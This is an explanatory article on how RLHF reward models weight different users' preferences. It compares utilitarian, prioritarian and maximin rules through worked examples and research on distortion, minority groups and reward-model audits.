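# Utilitarian, prioritarian and maximin weighting of users' wellbeing in AI training objectives

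## The three rules and how a reward model learns from users

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's judgments of the assistants' answers. A person compares two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Training on many thousands of these choices steers the assistant towards the kind of answer people prefer. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The same model then serves all users, who want different things from it. Training therefore determines how much weight one person's interests get relative to another's, often without anyone having chosen those weights.

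Economists state such exchange rates openly with a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's wellbeing into one score for the whole population. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) proposed these functions as an ideal benchmark for the goals of AI systems and noted that they should appeal to developers, who already train systems by maximising a score. The utilitarian formula, or sum rule, goes back to Jeremy Bentham and adds up everyone's wellbeing. The prioritarian formula, or priority rule, also adds, but counts a gain for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) dates its prominence to a 1991 lecture by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The maximin rule, which economists associate with John Rawls, counts only the position of the worst off.

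All three rules take wellbeing levels as input. A person's wellbeing level is a number for how well their life goes, on a scale that allows comparison between people. It is different from how much the person benefits from one good answer. A user who is worse off, meaning their wellbeing level is low, may still get excellent help from an assistant, while a rich and contented user is worse served if the model handles their language badly. Standard training records only which of two answers people choose, and measures neither quantity.

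### From comparisons to a score

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence of gathering comparisons, fitting a reward model to them, and then training the assistant to earn high scores from that model. Each comparison consists of a prompt x, the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻. The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r(x, y). It is often a language model with a one-number output on top, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

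Nobody supplies the correct scores. Developers look for scores that make the recorded choices likely, and for that they need a formula linking scores to choices. The common one comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

Pr(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

Pr(y beats y′) is the probability that a person who sees both answers to prompt x prefers y. The answers' scores are r(x, y) and r(x, y′), and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if y's score is 1 point higher, 88 per cent if it is 2 points higher, and 95 per cent if it is 3 points higher.

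To fit the model, developers adjust the network until this sum over all recorded comparisons is as small as they can make it (log is the natural logarithm):

Loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]))

A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other answer, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points lower. Minimising the loss finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

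If 60 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B for the same prompt, the reward model's fitted score for A is higher than its score for B by log(60/40), about 0.41. If 95 preferred A, the gap would be log(95/5), about 2.9. The gap depends only on the share of people who prefer A, and is the same whether they care a great deal or hardly at all.

The loss also does not identify who made each comparison. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on differences between raters, describes this as dropping the annotator index and points out that the resulting fit need not correspond to any individual. A single model fitted to everyone's comparisons without that index is called a pooled reward model. Pooling is usually defended by assuming that all annotators share the same underlying preference mechanism, an assumption *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states explicitly. On that assumption, a 60–40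 split is noise around a common opinion. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, instead write a separate Bradley–Terry formula for each person, with that person's own utility in place of the shared score. If people do differ in this way, the pooled data show only an average of their choice probabilities.

It also matters how closely people's choices track their interests. Statisticians model this with a precision parameter, η, that multiplies the difference in a person's utilities. If y is better for someone by 0.1, they pick y about 52 per cent of the time when η = 1 and practically always when η = 100. When comparisons are this sharp, a tiny advantage produces almost the same choices as an enormous one, so the pooled data show only how many people favour each option.

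Pooling users' comparisons involves a choice of voting rule, even before wellbeing is considered. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) identify the rule for an idealised case, with unlimited data and a score for each answer that can be set independently. The fitted scores then rank answers by their Borda score, which is the share of comparisons an answer wins against a randomly drawn rival. This follows because each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one at the minimum of the loss, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. Other rules can produce a different winner from the same ballots. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which Borda counting puts C first, instant-runoff voting puts A first, and ranked pairs puts B first.

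### From the score to the assistant's behaviour

The fitted score becomes the target for the next stage. A policy, π, is the way a trained model answers, described by the probabilities π(y | x) of its possible answers y to each prompt x. Developers start from a reference model with policy π₀, which already writes competent text, and look for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

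The average runs over prompts and over the answers that π gives to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those same answers, and it equals zero when the two policies are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving, so a larger β keeps the new policy closer to the reference model.

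If training finds the exact optimum, π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)). In the earlier example, answer A beat answer B by 60 votes to 40. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, the trained model gives A 60 per cent of the time with β = 1, 88 per cent with β = 5 and 98 per cent with β = 10. A modest majority among the people asked can become near-unanimity in the output, which is why Halpern and colleagues warn that small errors of aggregation can grow at this stage.

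Some developers use direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. This does not change whose preferences count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that the method has the same aggregation problem because it still contains an implicit reward difference.

### What a vote leaves out

A comparison records which of two options a person prefers, but not how much they stand to gain or how well their life was already going.

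The first omission can be partly corrected. Suppose 60 users do very slightly better with A and 40 do much worse. If users always choose the option that is better for them, their choices are the same as if the 60 did much better and the 40 very slightly worse. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent throughout from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under some structural conditions, two comparisons per person can identify the mix of preference types. The time people take to answer may also give some information about how strong their preferences are.

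The second and more fundamental omission is how well off each user already is. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a constant added to all of one person's utilities cancels out. A user whose wellbeing is 3 and who would gain 1 from answer A has the same choice probabilities as a user at 8 who would also gain 1. On this model, no number of comparisons between answers can show who is worse off, so that information has to come from another source.

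This is why counting votes hides the question of distribution. A developer who only counts votes can neither favour the worse off nor deliberately choose not to. Once the developer writes down wellbeing levels and combines them, any formula implies a view about distribution. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that even optimising an unweighted average is a statement about how value should be distributed. An unweighted average treats a unit of wellbeing as worth the same whoever receives it. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everybody 2 with an answer that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, so a utilitarian is indifferent, while somebody averse to inequality prefers the even split. People can argue about that verdict because the wellbeing levels are explicit.

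### The rules as formulas

Let w₁, …, wₙ be the wellbeing levels of n users under some policy. Each rule assigns the policy a social score W, and the best policy is the one with the highest W.

Sum rule: W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Priority rule: W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

Maximin rule: W = min(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

In the priority rule, g is strictly increasing and strictly concave, so more wellbeing is always better, but each extra unit a person gains adds less than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four people at levels 10, 2, 25 and 5. Moving 3 units from the first person to the second changes the levels to 7, 5, 25 and 5. The total stays at 42, so the sum rule ranks the two distributions equally. Every version of the priority rule ranks the second distribution higher, because g rises more between 2 and 5 than between 7 and 10.

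There are many such functions. A convenient family, for positive wellbeing levels, has one adjustable number, the inequality aversion γ:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), and g(w) = log w when γ = 1

At γ = 0 this is w, so the priority rule becomes the sum rule. A case that Parfit took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel shows how much the value of γ matters. A parent must choose between moving to the city, which leaves a healthy child at 20 and an ill child at 10, and moving to the suburb, which leaves them at 25 and 9. The sum rule favours the suburb, 34 to 30, while maximin favours the city, 10 to 9. With γ = 1, the priority rule still favours the suburb, but with γ = 2 it narrowly favours the city, −0.150 to −0.151. Committing to the priority rule therefore tells us little without a value for γ.

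Maximin ranks wellbeing levels of 3, 5 and 9 equally with levels of 3, 6 and 6, because both have a minimum of 3. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second worst off, then the third worst off if those are also equal, and so on. Here it prefers the second set of levels, because 6 exceeds 5.

*Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026) treats the sum rule as the limit of the priority rule as g approaches a straight line, and leximin as the limit as g becomes increasingly concave. The rules differ in what a developer must know about users' wellbeing. The sum rule requires only comparing gains and losses between people, while the priority rule also requires comparing their levels. Maximin requires comparing levels to find who is lowest, but not measuring the gaps between them.

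In theory, users' preferences are no harder to learn under one rule than another. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) analyses training with a separate reward for each party and finds that utilitarian and worst-off-party objectives have the same statistical rate of learning. The choice between them mainly affects what the model is trained to optimise.

### The weight on one user

A training step changes the policy a little, and so moves each user's wellbeing by some small amount Δw₁, Δw₂, …, Δwₙ. Calculus gives the effect on the social score:

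ΔW ≈ (∂W/∂w₁)Δw₁ + (∂W/∂w₂)Δw₂ + … + (∂W/∂wₙ)Δwₙ

Each user's change in wellbeing is multiplied by the derivative ∂W/∂wᵢ, called the welfare weight on user i. This weight is how much the social score rises when user i's wellbeing rises by a small unit and everyone else's stays the same.

For the sum rule, the welfare weight is 1 for every user. For the priority rule, it is g′(wᵢ), the slope of g at that user's level, which equals wᵢ^(−γ) in the family above. For maximin, it is 1 for the worst-off user and 0 for everyone else. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) used this equivalence to put Rawlsian and Benthamite rules into one format. If thirty users tie for the lowest level, lifting one of them does not lift the minimum, so the weight of 1 applies to the thirty as a group, and only when all of them gain.

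In the middle case, suppose one user is at level 3 and another is at level 7. With γ = 1, their weights are 1/3 and 1/7, so a small gain for the first user counts 2.3 times as much as the same gain for the second. With γ = 2 the ratio is 5.4, and with γ = 10 it is nearly 4,800, which for most purposes is maximin. Hammitt notes that only the ratios matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the ranking of policies. For large changes, he uses the average slope of g over the interval. With γ = 1, a rise from 3 to 4 has an average weight of log(4/3), or about 0.29, which is between the weights of 0.33 at the start and 0.25 at the end.

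Economists more often attach such weights to money. Saez and Stantcheva describe social marginal welfare weights as the value society puts on providing an additional dollar. In Hammitt's derivation, the priority rule weights a dollar by the wellbeing it buys for a person multiplied by the slope g′ at that person's level of wellbeing, while the weight on wellbeing itself is the slope alone.

A current training method already uses this formula. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) spreads a limited budget of human labels over many simulated users and fills the rest with AI-generated labels. The method estimates how much each extra label would improve a user's data and multiplies that estimate by a power of the user's current utility, which is the derivative above with a small constant added to the utility. The stronger setting corresponds to γ = 6, which gives a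 user at utility 0.7 about 2.5 times the weight of a user at 0.9. Utility here means how accurately the labels represent a user's preferences, so the extra weight goes to users whose preferences are represented less accurately, regardless of how well off they are in life.

Hu and Chen worked backward from decisions to welfare weights. They took a trained classifier, assumed how much each person benefits from its decisions, and solved for the weights that would make those decisions optimal. At an optimum, weight times marginal benefit must be the same for everyone, so the implied weight is high where the marginal benefit is low. In this sense, even a system whose makers never thought about distribution has welfare weights.

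### Four policies for a hundred users

Suppose a company has 100 users and must release one model to all of them. Group 1 has 60 users, who are moderately well off. Group 2 has 10 users, who are the best off, and Group 3 has 30 users, who are the worst off. Group 2 is a minority only in number. The company can train any of four policies. The table lists wellbeing levels per person under each policy, and the last column gives the total for all 100 users.

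| Policy | Group 1 (60 users) | Group 2 (10 users) | Group 3 (30 users) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 8 | 3 | 590 |
| Q | 6.8 | 10 | 3.2 | 604 |
| R | 6.4 | 8 | 4 | 584 |
| S | 5 | 6 | 4.1 | 483 |

If users compare the policies in pairs and nearly always choose the one they prefer, a pooled reward model gives P the highest score. The sum rule picks Q, the priority rule with γ = 1 picks R, and maximin picks S.

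## How much weight current reward models give each group

With sharp labels, the pooled reward model at the company with a hundred users gives the highest score to P, the policy that Group 1 likes best and Group 3 likes least, even though nobody there decided that Group 1 should prevail. A developer can work out the weights behind such a result from who supplied the labels on each kind of question and how closely those people's choices follow their interests.

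### A randomly drawn labeller

For a single question with two answers, the fitted scores reproduce each answer's share of the labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues extend this result to many questions, proving that a pooled model gives each user the same average welfare they would get from a lottery that, for each question, randomly draws one of the people who labelled it and follows that person's choice.

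The proof assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of some fixed features of the answers, and that questions come up in the same proportions in use as in training. It also assumes that the trained model chooses between two answers with the Bradley–Terry probabilities implied by their scores, rather than always choosing the higher-scoring one. At the minimum of the loss, the model's choice probabilities and the labellers' choice frequencies have the same average when each is multiplied by the difference in features between the two answers. Since utility is linear in those features, each user's average welfare is the same under the model's choices as under the labellers'. These averages are over all questions, so the model's choice probabilities may differ from the labellers' choice frequencies on any single question.

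The labelling records show roughly how much weight each group has. If Group 3 supplies 30 per cent of the labels on every topic, the lottery draws one of its members 30 per cent of the time. If it supplies only 5 per cent of the labels on housing benefit, its weight on that topic is nearer 5 per cent, whatever its share of users. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that developers already set these weights by choosing who enters the labelling pool.

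Calculations using data from 2,387 annotators who had compared language-model answers show that pooling can also harm individuals. When choices follow preferences very closely, some annotators end up worse off than if the model had answered at random. The same happens under the policy with the highest total welfare, so this harm is not specific to pooling.

The assumption about choice probabilities is the most fragile. Reinforcement learning can turn a 60–40 split in preferences into a model that gives the majority's answer 98 per cent of the time, so the other 40 per cent almost never get the answer they prefer. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) provides similar evidence from an experiment with the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. It compared a single model fitted to everyone's choices with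 several voting rules. The single model made the same decision as a non-proportional rule in 84 per cent of rounds. Five rules designed to give groups their proportional share agreed with the single model less often, and they left people at the 25th percentile of satisfaction more satisfied.

For questions with more than two answers, an answer's Borda score, or average win rate, is the better guide to how a reward model ranks it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that the model ranks answers by Borda score if the developer samples all pairs equally often and the model can give any answer any score.

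Both conditions matter. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three answers. Type A has utilities of 6, 1 and 4 for the answers, and type B has 3, 9 and 4. Raising the third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2 to 4 per cent moves the first answer ahead of the second, even with unlimited data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a construction in which a reward model that can only add up a fixed set of features misranks two answers that everybody ranks the same way.

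### Noisy labels and sharp labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a hypothetical college admissions assistant to show what a vote can miss. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. High-income students gain slightly, while low-income students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

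In this example, each person always picks the option that is better for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such labels, even with unlimited comparisons. Noisy labels carry more information, because a person who picks the better option 55 per cent of the time probably has less at stake than one who picks it 95 per cent of the time, if both choose with the same precision η.

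For example, in the company's choice between P and Q, P is better by 0.2 for the 60 members of Group 1, worse by 2 for the 10 members of Group 2 and worse by 0.2 for the 30 members of Group 3. At η = 1, Group 1 chooses P 55 per cent of the time, Group 2 chooses Q 88 per cent of the time and Group 3 chooses Q 55 per cent of the time. Q therefore gets 52 per cent of the labels, although 60 of the 100 users are better off under P. At η = 10, Group 1 chooses P 88 per cent of the time, and P gets 56 per cent of the labels.

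The full Borda count over all four policies changes in the same way. The average win rate is 58.8 per cent for Q and 56.2 per cent for P at η = 1, but 60.8 per cent for Q and 63.8 per cent for P at η = 10. The pooled model ranks the policy with the highest total wellbeing first when labels are noisy and the majority's favourite first when they are less noisy, even though no one's wellbeing has changed. Shirali and colleagues report a similar reversal when they halve the precision in their own example.

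It is possible to put these implied weights on the same footing as the welfare weights of the three rules. Treat the Borda score of P as the social score, and let pᵢ(b) be the probability that user i picks P over a rival policy b. If user i's wellbeing under P rises by a small unit, the Borda score rises in proportion to

η × average over rivals b of pᵢ(b) × (1 − pᵢ(b))

The product p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when the user is indifferent between the two policies, and falls towards zero as the user's preference gets stronger. The table shows the resulting weight per person at policy P, scaled so that a member of Group 1 has a weight of 1.

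| Source of the weights | Group 1 | Group 2 (best off) | Group 3 (worst off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Priority rule, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 2.33 |
| Pooled reward model, η = 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| Pooled reward model, η = 10 | 1 | 2.33 | 0.98 |

At η = 10, the pooled model gives the best-off group about the same multiple as the priority rule gives the worst-off group. This happens only because P and R leave Group 2 equally well off, so a slight improvement to P would change many of that group's choices. If every member of Group 3 were 5 points better off under all four policies, the two pooled rows would not change.

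Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, apart from some unusual cases, pooling does rank answers by average utility when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Such disagreement behaves like ordinary noise. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because opinions about one answer split along income lines. The researchers also point out that the Borda score tends to discount extreme utilities, which can be useful because a model that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

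Shirali and colleagues examined 5,101 Americans' answers to a Pew survey question about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people with no party leaning. The third of the four answers won the Borda count, although each group ranked it only second or third. The fourth answer, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons also changed the Borda winner.

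### How far the average can fall

A utilitarian developer will want to know how much total wellbeing can be lost through pooling. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by a method's distortion. This is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the best average. In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and each user chooses by a Bradley–Terry formula with the same precision η.

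If every user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

This is 1.08 at η = 1, 2.5 at η = 5 and 5.0 at η = 10. It keeps growing as choices become sharper.

The proof uses a small minority with much at stake. Suppose that η = 10 and there are 1,000 users. For 91 of them, one special answer is worth 1 and every other answer is worth nothing. For the remaining 909, the special answer is worth nothing and every other answer is worth 0.02. The 91 nearly always choose the special answer, while the 909 choose against it only 55 per cent of the time. These effects cancel, so the special answer wins about half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. The data therefore look the same whichever answer is special, and a method choosing among many answers can only guess which one it is. Yet the special answer's average utility is 0.091,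 five times the 0.018 of any other.

More data of the same kind would not help. Collecting several comparisons from each user might, because a method could then detect that the same few people keep choosing one answer. But Gölz and colleagues show that even then, the limit applies to any method that avoids answers that lose to every rival by majority. Both standard RLHF and the main alternative they study avoid such answers.

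That alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use a reward score. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. Such a policy is the equilibrium of a game in which two players each propose a policy. The method's distortion equals the formula above, so in the worst case no method that uses one comparison per user can do better. This holds however the developer samples the pairs and however close the policy must stay to the reference model.

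RLHF has weaker guarantees. Gölz and colleagues prove that if the policy can move freely away from the reference model, its distortion is at most the square of the formula, or 25 at η = 10, and for large η it is at least about η. If the policy has to stay close to the reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially with η. In their example, nearly all the comparisons involve an answer c that the reference model almost never gives, so the policy must in effect choose between two other answers, a and b. Their scores mostly reflect how each did against c, and the policy chooses the one with far lower average utility.

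The exponential result depends on comparison pairs that are very different from the reference model's outputs. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, a reply cited in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, takes a more favourable view of RLHF, judging by its title.

These are worst cases, and the company's losses are much smaller. P has a total of 590 and Q has 604, a ratio of 1.02. Wojtowicz and colleagues likewise found only limited welfare losses from a random-labeller rule on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. They found no case in those data where a small group with intense preferences faced a large, nearly indifferent majority.

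A policy can do well on average and still serve one group badly. Group 3 has a wellbeing level of 3 under P and could have had 4.1 under S, a ratio of 1.37. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that Nash learning's guarantee applies to the population as a whole but not to its subgroups. Using people's ratings of four coffees, they compared Nash learning with their own method, which can give different groups different answers. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with their method. A company that has to give everybody the same policy cannot use their method.

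### Small and distinctive groups

An earlier result concerns the groups that a single reward model fits badly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, compared the parameters of a pooled reward model with those of a model fitted to one group alone. They proved that

distance between the two sets of parameters ≥ ε(1 − s) / (4D)

Here s is the group's share of the labels, D is a cap on the size of the answers' features, and ε measures how distinctive the group is. Specifically, ε is how much further the group's choice probabilities are from those of some comparison group than any other group's are. A second theorem extends the result to the trained policy. Under the group's own reward function, the policy falls short of the best one for that group by at least a constant times ε(1 − s).

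The bound depends much more on distinctiveness than on size. Shrinking a group from 30 per cent of the labels to 1 per cent only raises the factor 1 − s from 0.7 to 0.99, whereas doubling ε doubles the bound. The bound is a minimum, so the real loss may be far larger. It does not depend on wellbeing levels. If the company's three groups were equally distinctive, the bound would be highest for Group 2, which is the smallest and best off.

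The accompanying experiments trained a single reward model on the differing preferences of two groups and varied the ratio of majority to minority users. They used models that are now several generations old, with GPT-4 in place of human annotators. The table shows the share of test comparisons in which the reward model agreed with each group.

| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Total |
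|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6 : 1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10 : 1 | 0.716 | 0.42 | 0.568 |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority occurs between 1:1 and 2:1. Random guessing would score 0.5, so from 2:1 onwards the reward model predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than chance. The total is the plain average of the two groups' accuracies. If the developer instead tested on data with the same 10:1 mix as the training set, overall accuracy would be 0.689, marginally higher than at 1:1, and would not reveal the problem.

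The assistants trained on these reward models showed the same pattern. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 use each group's preferences to compare each assistant's answers with those the model gave before this training. When the ratio of majority to minority was 10:1, the trained assistant won 55 per cent of the time by the majority's preferences and 45 per cent by the minority's. By this measure, the minority would have been better served without the training. As a remedy, Chakraborty and colleagues propose training for whichever group currently does worst, which is a version of maximin.

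Averaging people's values can give a minority less than proportional influence, even when the developer knows every person's preferences exactly. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a proposal to describe each person's values as a list of numbers, one for each feature of an outcome, and then average the lists. They modeled a population with two groups and measured how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. The share of disagreements the minority wins is always smaller than its share of the population.

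The shortfall grows with disagreement. By their formula, a minority of 30 per cent wins about 26 per cent of disputes if the groups agree on half of all questions, and about 13 per cent if they agree on only one question in six. The random-labeller lottery would give it 30 per cent in both cases. Feffer and colleagues also find that if the groups can misreport their values strategically, the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome where neither group randomises. These figures come from averaging lists of values, whereas reward models are trained on pooled labels, so the figures do not carry over to them directly.

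### Which groups reward models agree with

Two audits from 2025 tested existing reward models on people's recorded views. The larger one, *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), tested nine reward models on a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from around the world had scored competing answers to their own prompts. For each pair of answers, it checked whether the reward model and the user preferred the same one. It then calculated the agreement rate for each demographic group and the gap between the highest and lowest.

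| Attribute | Gap between highest and lowest group, across nine reward models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 |

Differences by ethnicity were statistically significant in all nine models, and differences by religion and location in eight. The size of the gaps is harder to interpret because the dataset has many more categories for religion than for gender, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to grow with the number of groups, especially when some are small. The dataset may also over-represent English speakers and people with internet access.

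Li and colleagues suggest that these gaps arise partly because data labelling is unevenly spread across the world. Their results give this some support, since two reward models of the same size and family, trained on different preference data, had religion gaps of 14.9 and 9.9 points. They also tried to reduce the gaps by training reward models to give equal scores to answers written from different groups' perspectives. In one model the average gap fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but its score on a standard test of chat quality fell from 91.6 to 81.8.

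In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of some disadvantaged groups in the United States relatively closely. She compared seven reward models' scores for the possible answers to opinion-survey questions with the answers that 60 demographic groups had given. The best-matched groups were largely the same across models, and the closest match was with people from the South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked relatively high. A developer who assumed that reward models served worse-off users less well could therefore correct in the wrong direction.

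Both audits measure each group's agreement with the reward model, which is only an indirect measure of the group's weight. Agreement will be high for a group that shares the majority's tastes, even if none of its members labelled anything, and may be low for a group with unusual tastes that supplied its full share of labels. To find the weights, a developer also needs the labelling records.

### Multiplying a group's comparisons

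An obvious way to give an underweighted group more weight is to count its comparisons more than once, either by copying them or by multiplying their terms in the loss. This shifts the reward model. In experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, changing the mix from 10:1 to even raised minority accuracy from 0.42 to 0.704 and lowered majority accuracy from 0.716 to 0.668.

Suppose the company wants to help Group 3 and counts each of its comparisons k times. Labels are sharp, every user compares every pair of policies once, and a user who is indifferent gives half a win to each side. The four policies then collect these numbers of wins:

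P: 195

Q: 150 + 30k

R: 75 + 60k

S: 90k

At k = 1, P wins with 195 to Q's 180. Doubling Group 3's comparisons makes Q the winner with 210. Most of the benefit then goes to Group 2, whose members rise from 8 to 10, while those in Group 3 rise only from 3 to 3.2. Tripling Group 3's comparisons makes S the winner, with 270 against 255 for R.

No multiplier makes R the sole winner, although the priority rule with γ = 1 chooses it. R overtakes Q only when k exceeds 2.5, and at exactly that point S overtakes R. This happens because Group 3 slightly prefers S, which gives each of its members 4.1 instead of 4. With sharp labels, that difference of 0.1 produces as clear a vote as the 1.4 that each member of Group 1 loses in moving from R to S, so multiplying the votes amplifies the small gain along with the large ones. Moving from R to S gives Group 3 a total of 3 points of wellbeing, while the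 other users lose 104.

Giving Group 3's comparisons extra weight works better when labels are noisy. At η = 1, Group 3's members choose S over R only 52 per cent of the time, so their comparisons reflect how little is at stake. R is then the sole winner for any multiplier between about 1.5 and 29. Doubling Group 3's comparisons therefore selects R when labels are noisy, but Q when they are sharp.

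Wojtowicz and colleagues use separate symbols for the two kinds of weight. A labelling weight λ sets how often the lottery draws a person and copies their choice. A welfare weight w multiplies a person's utility from the outcome, and a wellbeing floor also adds to w. If a developer applies the priority rule's weights to the company's wellbeing levels, Group 3's extra 0.1 under S counts as 0.1 times its weight, and R ranks above S at any precision. To do that, the developer must know how much each group gains and how well off it already is, and copied comparisons don't provide either.

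## Deciding who is worse off and measuring wellbeing on one scale

The company's table lists a wellbeing level for every group under every policy, but a real developer does not have these numbers. Before applying any rule, the developer must decide who counts as disadvantaged and how to put different people's wellbeing on one scale. Each decision can affect which policy is selected as much as the choice of rule does.

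### Worse off, worse served and few in number

People who want a model to do more for disadvantaged or minority users may mean those who are worse off, those the model serves less well, or those whose group has few members among the users or labellers.

A group may be small, poorly served by the assistant or badly off, in any combination. Icelandic lawyers are a tiny minority among the users of a global assistant, and it may write poor Icelandic, but most of them live well. Low-paid workers who write in Hindi may be far more numerous and much worse off. A poor group can also be well served. Suppose that without the assistant, Group 3 would be at 1 and Group 1 at 6.5, and that policy P raises Group 3 by 2, to 3, and Group 1 by only 0.5, to 7. Group 3 is then the worst off, even though it gains four times as much from the model as Group 1 does.

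Maximin and the priority rule both depend on who is worse off, so both would still favour Group 3 in this case. The sum rule depends only on the size of the gains, so it favours a badly served group only if better service would bring large gains. None of the rules gives anyone extra weight for belonging to a minority. Group size doesn't affect maximin, but under the sum and priority rules a smaller group is at a disadvantage, because a gain of 1 for each of 10 people adds less than the same gain for each of 30.

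Training methods named after these rules often measure who is worse served by the model rather than who is worse off. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, looks for the group with the lowest reward from the model's answers. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) distinguish this group from the statistical minority, whose rewards are harder to estimate. They prove that the lowest-reward group is the one whose preferences, turned into a policy, spread probability most evenly over the possible answers. Roughly, this is the group that cares least which answer it gets, or whose labels are noisiest, and neither trait has much to do with being poor or ill.

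Philosophers who defend the priority rule usually apply it to wellbeing over a whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on prioritarianism defines the levels in its formula as lifetime wellbeing. On that view, a wealthy person having a terrible week is still better off than someone who has been poor since childhood and is having a good week. A reward score covers only a single answer, so arguments for helping people whose lives go badly don't automatically support helping people whose reward scores are low.

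Institutions that allocate scarce goods have long had to distinguish need from benefit. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) takes three principles from the political theorist Jon Elster. The first gives priority to people with the lowest wellbeing beforehand, as most homelessness services in the United States do, and as organ waiting lists do by favouring the sickest patients. The second favours people who will be best off afterwards, which is how some selective schools choose pupils, even if the school adds little. The third favours people who will improve the most, so battlefield triage passes over both the soldiers who will recover anyway and those whom treatment cannot save.

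Suppose the company currently runs P and can improve the model for only one group. If it chooses by need, it will help Group 3, which is at 3. If it chooses by the greatest improvement per person, it will help Group 2, whose members gain 2 under Q, while members of Group 3 can gain at most 1.1 under any policy. Choosing by need can produce a lower total. Das notes that transplanting healthier patients earlier might produce better results overall, but that many people think it harms a society if its members feel they could be abandoned.

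### Which users get worse answers

Researchers call it a quality-of-service harm when a model is less useful to some social groups than to others. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) attributes these harms largely to data, because developers' scraping, filtering and preference collection all over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries.

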